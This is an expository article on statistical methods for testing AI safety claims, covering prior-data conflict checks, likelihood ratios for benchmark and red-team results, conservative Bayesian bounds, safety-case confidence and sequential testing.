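The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), with mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). It can be read roughly as the knowledge gained from *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials. With a beta prior, the prior predictive distribution is the beta-binomial:

*m*(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · B(*k* + *a*, *n* − *k* + *b*) / B(*a*, *b*)

where *n* is the number of new trials, C(*n*, *k*) again counts the ways to choose which *k* of them fail, and B(*x*, *y*) is the beta function, which for whole numbers equals (*x* − 1)!(*y* − 1)!/(*x* + *y* − 1)!.

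Evans and Moshonov give a small example with 10 trials and a Beta(5, 20) prior, which puts most of its weight on rates below one half. Nine events give a p-value of about 0.0001, a clear conflict, while one event gives a p-value of 0.74.

For the running example, suppose a hesitant developer holds the prior Beta(1, 9999) on the failure rate and a confident one holds Beta(10, 99990). Both priors have a mean of 1 in 10,000, so both developers expect 2 failures in 20,000 trials on average. But the hesitant developer is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 4.6 in 10,000, while the confident developer is 99% sure that it is below 1.9.

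Under the hesitant prior, zero failures is the most probable outcome and each further failure is about two-thirds as probable as the last. Counts of six or more are therefore the ones no more probable than six, and their total probability is (2/3)⁶, or 0.09. Under the confident prior, the same counts have a total probability of 0.03. At the conventional cut-off of 0.05, six failures conflict with the confident developer's prior but not with the hesitant developer's.

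| Prior | Middle 90% of failure rates, per 10,000 | p-value for 6 failures | Estimated rate afterwards (posterior mean), per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.05 to 3.0 | 0.088 | 2.3 |
| Beta(10, 99990) | 0.54 to 1.6 | 0.027 | 1.3 |
| Beta(100, 999900) | 0.84 to 1.2 | 0.018 | 1.04 |
| Rate exactly 1 in 10,000 | none | 0.017 | 1 |

The difference comes from the spread of the priors. The hesitant developer's prior gave some probability to rates around 3 in 10,000, at which 6 failures would be ordinary. The confident developer's prior gave such rates almost no probability, so that developer could explain 6 failures only as bad luck at a lower rate. As confidence grows, the p-value falls towards 0.017, the result of the binomial test for a system exactly at the limit. The last column shows that the confident developer also changes the estimate least, despite the greater conflict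 with the data, because the same data shift a more confident prior less.

Evans and Moshonov warn against skipping the calculation and checking only where the observed rate, 3 in 10,000, falls in the prior, because a wide range of rates may fit the data. Six failures in 20,000 trials are also reasonably compatible with a rate of 1.5 in 10,000, which the confident developer had considered possible. The shortcut would make the conflict look far worse than the calculated 0.03 does, because this developer gave rates of 3 in 10,000 or higher a probability of about 7 in a million.

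#### Why a uniform prior never conflicts

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every count from 0 to 20,000 equally probable, so the p-value is always 1. Evans and Moshonov think this is right, because data can't contradict a prior that favours no failure rate.

A developer could therefore adopt a uniform prior to avoid ever being contradicted. But that would be a strange way to support a safety claim, because the prior gives a 99.99% probability that the system's failure rate exceeds 1 in 10,000. It gives only a 0.035% probability of 6 or fewer failures in 20,000 trials. A count that low would be surprisingly good news, but the check would miss this because it uses only the probability of each individual count.

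The guarantee holds only when the evaluator sets the number of trials in advance. Suppose the evaluator had instead planned to stop at the sixth failure, which came on trial 20,000. The p-value under the same uniform prior is then 6/20,000, or 0.0003, by Evans and Moshonov's formula for that design.

### What happens as data accumulate

Evans and Jang (2011), in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*, report a theorem of theirs about very large samples. For many common models and priors, the p-value converges to

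Π( π(*p*) ≤ π(*p**) )

where *p** is the true failure rate, π is the prior's density and Π is probability under the prior. This is the prior probability of all rates that the developer considered no more plausible than the true one. With enough data, then, the check measures how far out in the tails of the prior the truth lies.

Suppose the true rate is 3 in 10,000. As the evaluator runs more trials, the p-value falls towards about 8 in a million for the confident developer but settles near 0.05 for the hesitant one, because the hesitant developer's prior gave a 5% chance to rates of 3 in 10,000 or more. With 600 failures in 2 million trials, a binomial test would decisively reject the claim of "at most 1 in 10,000", but the hesitant developer's prior would still be on the borderline of conflict.

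The check therefore tests the developer's confidence and can't replace a test of whether the failure rate is within the limit. A developer can make a conflict less likely by choosing a vaguer prior, so anyone who reads "no prior-data conflict" should look at how much probability the prior gave to unacceptable failure rates. If that probability was substantial, the safety claim was weak even before the new results.

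### Other ways to check a prior

A surprising result should change the developer's mind more than expected. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, build their check on this. They measure the change with a divergence between the prior and the posterior, the best-known version being the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*y*) = ∫ π(*p* | *y*) · log[ π(*p* | *y*) / π(*p*) ] d*p*

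The p-value is the probability that data drawn from the prior predictive distribution would produce a divergence at least as large as the observed one. In the running example, it is 0.09 for the hesitant developer and 0.03 for the confident one, the same as Evans and Moshonov's p-values.

The two methods can disagree when the data are continuous measurements, because Evans and Moshonov's p-value may then change if the evaluator expresses the same sufficient statistic on another scale, while the divergence doesn't. In large samples, the prior that can't be in conflict under the divergence check is also different: it is the Jeffreys prior rather than the uniform one. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (Chakraborty, Nott and Evans, 2022) adapts the divergence check to models that researchers can simulate but whose likelihood they can't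 calculate.

Both checks can also flag a system for being safer than the prior predicted. If the confident developer's system failed only 3 times in 200,000 trials, when the prior predicted about 20 failures, Evans and Moshonov's p-value would be about 0.007. The prior would be wrong, but few regulators would worry about an error in that direction.

An evaluator who cares about one kind of error can use the method of Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*. They place the developer's prior in a larger family of priors, indexed by a number γ, with the original prior at γ₀. The test statistic is

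*S*(*y*) = d/dγ log *m*(*y* | γ), evaluated at γ = γ₀

which is how quickly the observed data would become more probable if the prior began to change in the chosen direction. Suppose the evaluator mixes in a small amount of an alternative prior. *S* is then the data's prior predictive probability under the alternative, divided by their probability under the original, minus 1. If the alternative to the confident prior has the same shape parameter *a* but three times the mean, *S* rises with every extra failure. Six failures in 20,000 trials still give 0.03, but 3 failures in 200,000 now give a p-value close to 1.

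However, the check can miss conflicts in directions the evaluator didn't choose. Nott and colleagues demonstrated this on a quantum physics problem by building checks from two different expansions of the prior. Each check worked best on data simulated from its own family of priors. For binomial data, they also showed that mixing in a uniform prior approximately reproduces Evans and Moshonov's check in large samples, and mixing in the Jeffreys prior reproduces the divergence check.

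Posterior predictive checks are more common in applied statistics, but they suit this purpose badly because they compare the data with predictions from a posterior that has been updated on the same data. In the running example, the posterior predictive probability of 6 or more failures in another 20,000 trials is 0.33 for the hesitant developer and 0.07 for the confident one, so the conflict at the 5% level disappears. Nott and colleagues add that p-values from these checks can be hard to compare across problems when analysts choose the test statistic casually, and that several statisticians have proposed corrections.

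Posterior predictive checks are more useful for finding faults in the sampling model. For example, an evaluator could compare the largest number of failures from a single prompt with what the fitted model predicts. Fitting the model adjusts the overall failure rate, but a model with independent trials still won't fit failures that cluster on one prompt.

### Several known failure modes

A developer who tracks several failure modes needs a prior over all their rates at once. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to this case. With *J* failure modes and a category 0 for trials without a failure, Dirichlet(*a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*_J) gives category *i* a mean probability of *a*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the *a*'s. If each trial falls into exactly one category, the sufficient statistic is the list of counts *f* = (*f*₀, *f*₁, …, *f*_J), and its prior predictive probability is

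*m*(*f*) = [ *n*! / (*f*₀! *f*₁! ⋯ *f*_J!) ] · B(*a* + *f*) / B(*a*)

Here B(*a*) is the beta function for a list of numbers. When the numbers are whole, it equals the product of the (*a*ᵢ − 1)! divided by (Σ*a*ᵢ − 1)!. The expression *a* + *f* adds the two lists term by term. The check is the same as before but uses lists of counts instead of single counts.

Suppose the confident developer knows two failure modes, inventing a tool's output and helping with a crime, and expects each to account for half of the failures. The prior Dirichlet(99990, 5, 5) expresses this without changing the developer's beliefs about the total failure rate. If the 6 failures include 3 of each kind, the p-value is about 0.03. If all 6 are invented tool outputs, it falls to about 0.007, because the mix of failures, as well as their number, differs from what the developer expected. A check on the total alone would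 give about 0.03 in both cases.

*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (Evans, Guttman and Li, 2017) describes how to obtain such a prior from an expert. The expert gives upper or lower bounds on each category's probability that they consider virtually certain, such as 99% certain. The analyst then places the peak of the prior inside the region those bounds allow and adjusts its spread until the region contains 99% of the probability. In the paper's worked example, which sorts 8,766 people into nine groups by blood type and disease, the resulting prior passes the conflict check with a p-value of about 1. A developer could provide such bounds without training in Bayesian statistics.

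The Dirichlet prior covers only the categories on the developer's list, so the check can't register a failure mode that nobody put there.

### What to do about a conflict

Statisticians agree much less about the response to a conflict than about how to find one.

One response to a conflict is to collect more data until the prior no longer matters. Evans and Moshonov call this scientifically justifiable and give a way to tell when there is enough data. The evaluator calculates the estimate with the developer's prior and again with a uniform one, and ignores the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. If the estimate is the peak of the posterior, the confident developer's prior gives 1.25 in 10,000 after 6 failures, while the uniform prior gives 3 in 10,000. If the system kept failing at 3 in 10,000, the two estimates would come within 0.1 in 10,000 of each other after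 about 2 million trials. The hesitant developer would need about 290,000. Collecting enough data to outweigh a confident prior is realistic for cheap chatbot replies but not for expensive agent tasks.

A conflict is worth investigating even when there is so much data that the prior has little effect on the conclusion. Nott and colleagues point out that it may reveal a defect in how the experts arrived at their prior, and the same defect could affect their other claims.

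Another response is to replace the prior with a weaker one. Evans and Moshonov think adjusting a prior until the conflict disappears is hard to justify. Evans and Jang offer a more disciplined method, which uses a "weakly informative" prior. Roughly, a new prior is weakly informative relative to the original if it would produce fewer conflicts in data generated according to the original. In the running example, the hesitant prior is weakly informative relative to the confident one. If the confident developer is right, a check with a 5% cut-off will flag the confident prior 2.7% of the time (at 6 or more failures) and the hesitant prior only about 0.3% of the time (at 8 or more). Measuring vagueness this way is safer than just widening the prior, because Evans and Jang found that in some models a prior with a very large variance produces more conflicts.

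Before seeing the data, the developer can write down a series of progressively weaker priors, then use the first one that doesn't conflict with the data. The final choice still depends on the data, but much less than if the developer could invent a new prior afterwards.

A weaker prior is also a weaker safety claim. The confident prior gives a 0.5% chance that the failure rate is above 2 in 10,000, and the hesitant prior gives 13.5%. A developer who switches from the first to the second after seeing 6 failures concedes that a failure rate that high was 27 times as likely as first stated. The developer would mislead readers by presenting the switch as a technical correction and then reporting that the data are consistent with the prior.

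The developer may instead keep the prior, since people with reasonable beliefs sometimes get unlikely results, but the conclusions then depend heavily on a disputed assumption. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, study inferences based on how much the data change the probability of each value. They show that these inferences are robust to small changes in the prior when the prior and the data don't conflict, but may not be when they do.

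The best response depends on what caused the conflict. In an example from Nott and colleagues, researchers base their prior on an earlier experiment, find a conflict, and then discover that someone misreported the earlier data. Correcting the prior is clearly right in that case. If nobody can find a cause, the developer should leave the original prior on the record, report the conflict, and publish estimates under both that prior and a weaker one. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend much the same comparison to see whether the conflict affects the conclusions that people care about. For the confident developer, the comparison would show that the estimated failure rate is above the claimed limit under either prior, and that the choice of prior changes only how far above.

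### Should a Bayesian test a prior at all?

Some Bayesians object to checking a prior against data. They say a prior expresses what a person believed before seeing the data, so the data can't show that it was the wrong description of those beliefs. In their view, the right response to surprising evidence is to use Bayes' theorem to compute the posterior. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes a widespread view in which the posterior "says it all" and learning consists of updating probabilities, with no place for attempts to refute a model. These critics object even more to a check that uses a p-value, because a p-value depends on the probabilities of results that never occurred.

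Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, reply that people are not good enough at stating their beliefs for a prior to have this protection. If they were, they could look at the data and write down their posterior directly, without Bayes' theorem. People who need the theorem to get from prior to posterior have no reason to think they stated their prior perfectly. Gelman and Yao prefer to treat the prior as a set of assumptions, which an analyst can check and revise like any others.

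Box replies that statistics involves two different tasks, estimating a model's unknown quantities and criticizing the model itself. For estimation, the analyst assumes the model is true and applies Bayes' theorem. To criticize the model, the analyst has to compare the observed data with data the model could have produced, and he thinks frequentist reasoning is indispensable for that.

The objection is strongest when people use a prior only to guide their own decisions. But a developer publishes a safety claim so that regulators and users will rely on it. They don't share the developer's prior and may have no reason to adopt it. Evans and Moshonov similarly say that checking for conflict is particularly relevant when other people will use the analysis. A regulator can accept that the confident developer sincerely believed in a rate near 1 in 10,000 and still want to know that results this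 bad had only a 3% chance of occurring if that belief was sound.

One of the main arguments for Bayesian inference is that it is coherent, meaning that all its conclusions follow from a single joint distribution. Gelman and Yao admit that checking gives up this guarantee, because the analyst is willing to discard that distribution when the data look too surprising. They accept the loss because they doubt that anyone can write down in advance a model that anticipates every way it might be wrong.

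## How far should new results move confidence in a claim that may be wrong?

A regulator who finds that new data conflict with a safety claim still has to decide how much less to believe the claim. A p-value can't settle this, because it describes how unusual the data would be if the claim were true and ignores how unusual they would be if it were false. The likelihood ratio makes that comparison. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds between them:

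odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

### Six failures and two alternatives

For *k* failures in *n* independent trials, the likelihood ratio of an alternative rate *p*₁ to the claimed rate *p*₀ is

(*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* · [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^(*n* − *k*)

In the running example, the developer claims a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the evaluator finds 6 failures in 20,000 trials. Suppose the only alternative the regulator considers is a rate of 1 in 1,000. Each failure is ten times as probable at that rate, so the six failures count a million to 1 against the claim. Each success is slightly more probable at the claimed rate, and the 19,994 successes together count about 66 million to 1 in its favour. Combined, the results favour the claim by about 66 to 1, even though the binomial test rejected it. This is because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials should have failed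 about 20 times, and 6 is further from 20 than from the 2 that the claim predicts.

The conclusion reverses if the alternative is a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. The six failures then favor the alternative by 729 to 1, while the successes favor the claim by only about 55 to 1, so the data as a whole favor the alternative by about 13 to 1.

Suppose the regulator starts 90% confident in the claim. If it assigns the other 10% entirely to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the six failures raise its confidence in the claim to 99.8%. If it splits the 10% equally between 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 10,000, the same failures lower its confidence to 57%. The reliability of a Bayesian comparison depends on its list of alternatives, because the method divides belief only among the listed hypotheses and can't reveal that all of them fit badly. The same problem arises with kinds of failure that nobody listed.

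The figure of 13 to 1 is also the most that these data can count against the claim, because 3 in 10,000 is the observed rate and no other rate makes the data more probable. An evaluator who picks that alternative after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. If the evaluator instead spreads the alternative evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the data count only about 3 to 1 against the claim. Confidence of 90% would then fall to about 75%, a smaller drop than many readers would expect from a p-value of 0.017.

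### The most that one result can prove

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to work out an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can move the odds under a fixed testing budget. If none of *n* independent prompts produces a harmful reply, the odds that the system has an elevated harm rate *p*ᵤ, and not an acceptable rate *p*ₛ, change by the factor

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

This factor is 0.77 for 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench) and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A regulator who started with even odds would still see a 43% chance of the higher rate. The table converts some of Kaur's results into odds, assuming throughout that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

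| Elevated rate | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 7 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 to 1 for the elevated rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.9 to 1 for the elevated rate |

A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even the riskier system would probably have passed. Kaur calculates the elevated rate at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight. It is approximately ln(1/*r*)/[2*n*(1 − *r*)], where *n* is the number of prompts and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. For 520 prompts and *r* = ½, it is about 1 in 750. A single failure carries more weight than a clean result when the elevated rate is below this value, and less when it is above.

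Kaur presents the second half of this finding as a defence of benchmarks, but it needs qualifying. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure on a logarithmic scale. But both results are evidence of safety at that rate, as Kaur acknowledges, because the riskier system should have failed about five times. One failure is evidence against safety, and is outweighed by the clean result, only when the elevated rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

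These comparisons concern how often a system fails. It takes much less evidence to weaken a claim that the system can't produce some output at all. If the procedure for confirming a harmful output gives a false alarm with probability ε, one confirmed output counts 1/ε to 1 against the claim, or 50 to 1 if the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 50.

How much evidence a regulator should require depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should require a clean result that moves the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

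#### Why attack success is the wrong measure

A red-team trial can provide more evidence than a prompt from a fixed list. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would draw harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that result is nine times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one, given equal numbers of each. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models fail on 1 in 1,000 prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000.

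A second campaign might succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failures of this campaign in a row would be weaker evidence than a single failure of the first. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failures would provide no evidence about which kind was being tested. The strength of the evidence depends on the procedure's discrimination, meaning how differently it performs on acceptable and unsafe models. Reporting only the success rate against unsafe models hides this difference between the two campaigns, because that rate is the same for both.

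To measure how well an attack distinguishes models with a dangerous capability from acceptable ones, a developer needs a reference model known to have the capability and an estimate of how often the attack works on acceptable models. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on those models.

#### What happens without independence

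Kaur's formula assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Suppose the 520 prompts are ten variants each of 52 templates, and the correlation within a template is 0.1. Under a beta-binomial model, the clean result then favors safety over an elevated rate of 1 in 100 by about 6 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 if the trials were independent.

That calculation still assumes that failures cluster equally in both kinds of system. If the unsafe system instead fails on every variant of one template in 100 and never on any other, while the acceptable system fails at random on one prompt in 200, the unsafe system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts and the acceptable system has only a 7% chance. A clean result would then favor the hypothesis that the system is unsafe by 8 to 1. An evaluator therefore has to consider both how many failures an unsafe system would have and how they would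 be distributed.

Even slight doubt about whether trials are independent can greatly weaken the evidence from clean results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. At one extreme, a system that fails once will fail every time, so a million clean trials are no stronger evidence than one. In the running example, 20,000 clean trials would have favoured the claim over a rate of 3 in 10,000 by 55 to 1 if they were independent. If the regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the trials are at this extreme, the ratio drops to about 3.4 to 1. Salako and Zhao applied their method to a nuclear plant's protection system and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

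### How doubt about a claim limits confidence in safety

Listing alternatives and giving each a probability is demanding for a regulator. Conservative Bayesian inference is less demanding. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 10,000", and then calculates the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this idea to systems such as new aircraft, whose makers claim extremely low accident rates. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as evidence that careful safety assessments are occasionally very wrong. Before the system starts operating, the probability of an accident on its next use is at most

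P(claim true) × claimed rate + P(claim false) × worst plausible rate

In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the accident rate is at most 1 in a billion flights, and certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The expected accident rate is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of this bound comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. If the manufacturer lowered its claim to 1 in a trillion and the assessor was still 99% sure, the bound would hardly change. Raising the assessor's confidence to 99.9% would cut the bound tenfold.

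Operation without accidents lowers the bound because it makes the claim more likely to be true and the worst rates hard to believe, since a system that bad would probably have had an accident by now. After *n* accident-free flights, the most dangerous remaining possibility is a rate of roughly 1 in *n*, which is high enough to matter but low enough that an accident may not have happened yet. The bound therefore falls only about as fast as the number of flights grows. In the example, it takes around 3,700 accident-free flights to bring the bound down to 1 in a million, and around 3.7 million to bring it within twice the claimed rate. In another case, from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor with 80% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses to reach a bound of 1 in 10,000.

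The method is less discouraging for more modest claims. Suppose the evaluator in the running example is initially 90% sure of the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 and thinks the rate can't exceed 1 in 100. The bound starts at about 11 in 10,000. It would fall to 1.4 in 10,000 after 1,000 clean trials and to 1.02 in 10,000 after 20,000 trials.

Even one failure would undo all of this. The evaluator said only that the rate is probably at most 1 in 10,000, which is consistent with a 90% belief that it is exactly zero. A failure rules out zero, and the worst-case prior can then leave all the probability on a rate of 1 in 100. This conclusion is far too cautious after 6 failures in 20,000 trials, because a rate of 1 in 100 would have produced about 200. To learn anything sensible from failures, the evaluator has to state more beliefs, such as a lower limit on the rate.

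### How self-driving cars show the value of prior confidence

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to data that include failures. They asked how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as American human drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A standard frequentist calculation, popularized by the RAND Corporation, gives 275 million miles.

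Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that it has succeeded needs only 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence, because moving the odds from 9:1 to 19:1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The argument for the car's safety therefore now depends mostly on the 90% confidence rather than on the road tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company could justify that confidence by adding a simple safety system that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as one that stops the car, and verifying it by conventional methods. They leave open how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars.

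A single fatality greatly changes the calculation. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The worst-case prior now places that 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, 1 in 10¹⁵ miles, and a death is nearly incompatible with such a rate. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on this lower limit, which may have seemed a minor detail. A company could also blame the death on bad luck and ask for more testing to restore its earlier claim. If it already had an extremely long clean record, it would need roughly another 9.2 billion fatality-free miles.

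#### When caution turns into optimism

The most pessimistic prior depends on the question, so an assessor can't guarantee a cautious answer just by choosing a pessimistic one. Zhao and colleagues compare asking how high the expected fatality rate could be with asking how low confidence in a particular limit could be. The worst prior for the expected rate places the doubt on a fairly high rate, while the worst prior for confidence in a limit places it just above the limit, where clean driving reduces it least.

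Reusing the first prior to answer the second question produces false confidence. For the same company, with 90% prior confidence and 10 million fatality-free miles, the prior that is worst for the expected rate gives 96% confidence that the cars are as safe as human drivers, but the true worst case is 91%. An assessor with a 95% threshold would mistakenly approve the cars while believing the analysis was conservative. Each new question needs its own proof of the worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) provides one for the probability that software will run without failure in the future.

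### Carrying confidence over to a new version

Developers often replace a system before anyone has gathered enough data on it, and would like to count its record as evidence about the replacement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines when this is justified. In the paper, an assessor has some confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, perhaps because engineers fixed known bugs, but accepts that the changes may have introduced new faults.

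Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its expected failure rate could be as high as 11%, because nothing limits how bad it might be if the 90% belief is wrong. Ten trials without a failure lower this upper bound to about 5 in 1,000, and 1,000 such trials lower it to 1.04 in 1,000. Further trials barely change the bound, and it can't fall below 1 in 1,000 because the assessor has stated no belief that either system is better than that.

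Littlewood and colleagues show that the assessor can get below this floor by stating a probability that the old system has no faults at all. If that probability is 50%, 10,000 clean trials of the new system reduce the bound to about 4 in 100,000. Such a belief may be defensible for a small, formally verified program, but it would be much harder to defend for a language model already known to misbehave occasionally.

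Even an assessor who is *certain* that the new system is no worse than the old one can become overconfident after testing by giving it the old system's prior. Reusing the prior is cautious before testing, because it gives the new system no credit for any improvement. But if the old system might have been terrible, the new one might be mediocre, and a mediocre system is more likely to pass the tests than a terrible one. Clean trials therefore reduce doubt less than the assessor thinks. In one of the paper's examples, the old system has an expected failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean trials of the new system, reusing the old prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 in 100,000, but the expected rate could be as high as 2.6 in 100,000.

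Doubt about whether a new version is as safe as the old one can outweigh the benefit of the old version's record. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose first version has driven the necessary 69 million fatality-free miles. If the assessor is certain that the second version is no worse, it needs no further driving. With 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and with 80% it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed from scratch. It needs more at 80% because the assessor has replaced a direct 90% belief in the car's safety with a weaker belief about how it compares with its predecessor. An AI developer who wants a new model to inherit an old model's safety claim should therefore say how sure it is that the new model is no worse, and why.

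### Can anyone put a number on confidence in a safety case?

All of these calculations need a probability that the claim is true. For a safety case, that means assigning a probability to a whole argument, much of which may not concern failure rates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to do this with part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They chose the part meant to show that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

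One proposal is to estimate a probability for each basic claim and then combine the estimates. For judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system, it includes an automated version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and revises them. The automated panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts. It also estimated a 67% probability that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown, and its answers varied little between runs.

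That consistency shows that the method is reproducible, but it is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. Good calibration on public forecasting questions also may not carry over to questions about a company's internal decisions.

Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities using two rules. One multiplies them, which assumes that the claims are independent. The other subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, which gives a lower limit on confidence without assuming independence. Under either rule, 95% confidence in the seven-component fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that developers could reach this for claims about uncertain future events, and a full safety case has many more parts. Every additional claim also lowers the total, even if spelling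 it out makes the argument better. Separate arguments for the same conclusion could raise confidence, but only if they don't share a weakness.

One objection to quantitative confidence methods is that they take too much work. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway, who found no empirical evidence that the methods were practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber estimate that an argument with about 350 parts would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They assume five minutes to judge each piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine, but that is rarely enough time to justify the numbers entered.

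The more serious objection is that nobody can show where the numbers come from. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that weighing the evidence made the reviewers examine it more carefully, but that they found the outputs "not directly useful". Someone can also rely on a number without understanding the argument behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever decides on a deployment should demonstrate that understanding, for example by explaining and challenging the safety case. The paper includes tests of this understanding, designed for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

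Leaving out the confidence level doesn't remove the doubt, however. A regulator who accepts the claimed rate at face value has in effect assumed 100% confidence. In the running example, with a worst plausible rate of 1 in 100, a regulator who is 95% confident in the claim of 1 in 10,000 faces a risk of up to about 6 in 10,000. At 99% confidence, it is up to about 2 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators could study how often past safety claims in their industry were wrong, and by how much, rather than rely on expert intuition to set the confidence level.

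## How can a claim be tested as results keep arriving?

Safety data usually arrive in batches. A developer logs new traffic every day, and an outside evaluator may run a few thousand trials, check the results, and then decide whether to run more. The binomial test's 5% error rate holds only if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. Sequential tests let the evaluator check the results after every trial while keeping the error rate at or below 5%.

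### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the evaluator in the running example repeats the binomial test after every 2,000 trials and rejects the claim the first time the p-value is 0.05 or less. Over 20,000 trials, that makes ten tests. If the system's true failure rate is exactly the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, the probability of a false rejection rises from 1.7%, for a single test after 20,000 trials, to about 8%. Two failures in the first 2,000 trials would be enough to reject the claim, even if the next 18,000 trials would have produced no failures.

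Each extra test of accumulating results raises the chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of finding a "significant" difference between two equally good treatments when each test uses the 5% level. It is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

Optional stopping, which means deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results are significant, is common. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing it. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, starts from the observation that ordinary confidence intervals can also lose their validity when an evaluator keeps updating them and uses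 them to decide when to stop.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the classic solution in 1945. His test compares two specific failure rates, such as the claimed 1 in 10,000 and an alternative of 3 in 10,000. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the claim and does one of three things:

- reject the claim if the ratio is at least (1 − β)/α
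- accept the claim if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α)
- otherwise run another trial

Here α is the error rate, as before, and β is the tolerated chance of accepting the claim when the alternative is true. The thresholds achieve these error rates approximately. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. Six failures in 20,000 trials give a ratio of about 13, which is between the thresholds, so under Wald's test the evaluator would continue testing.

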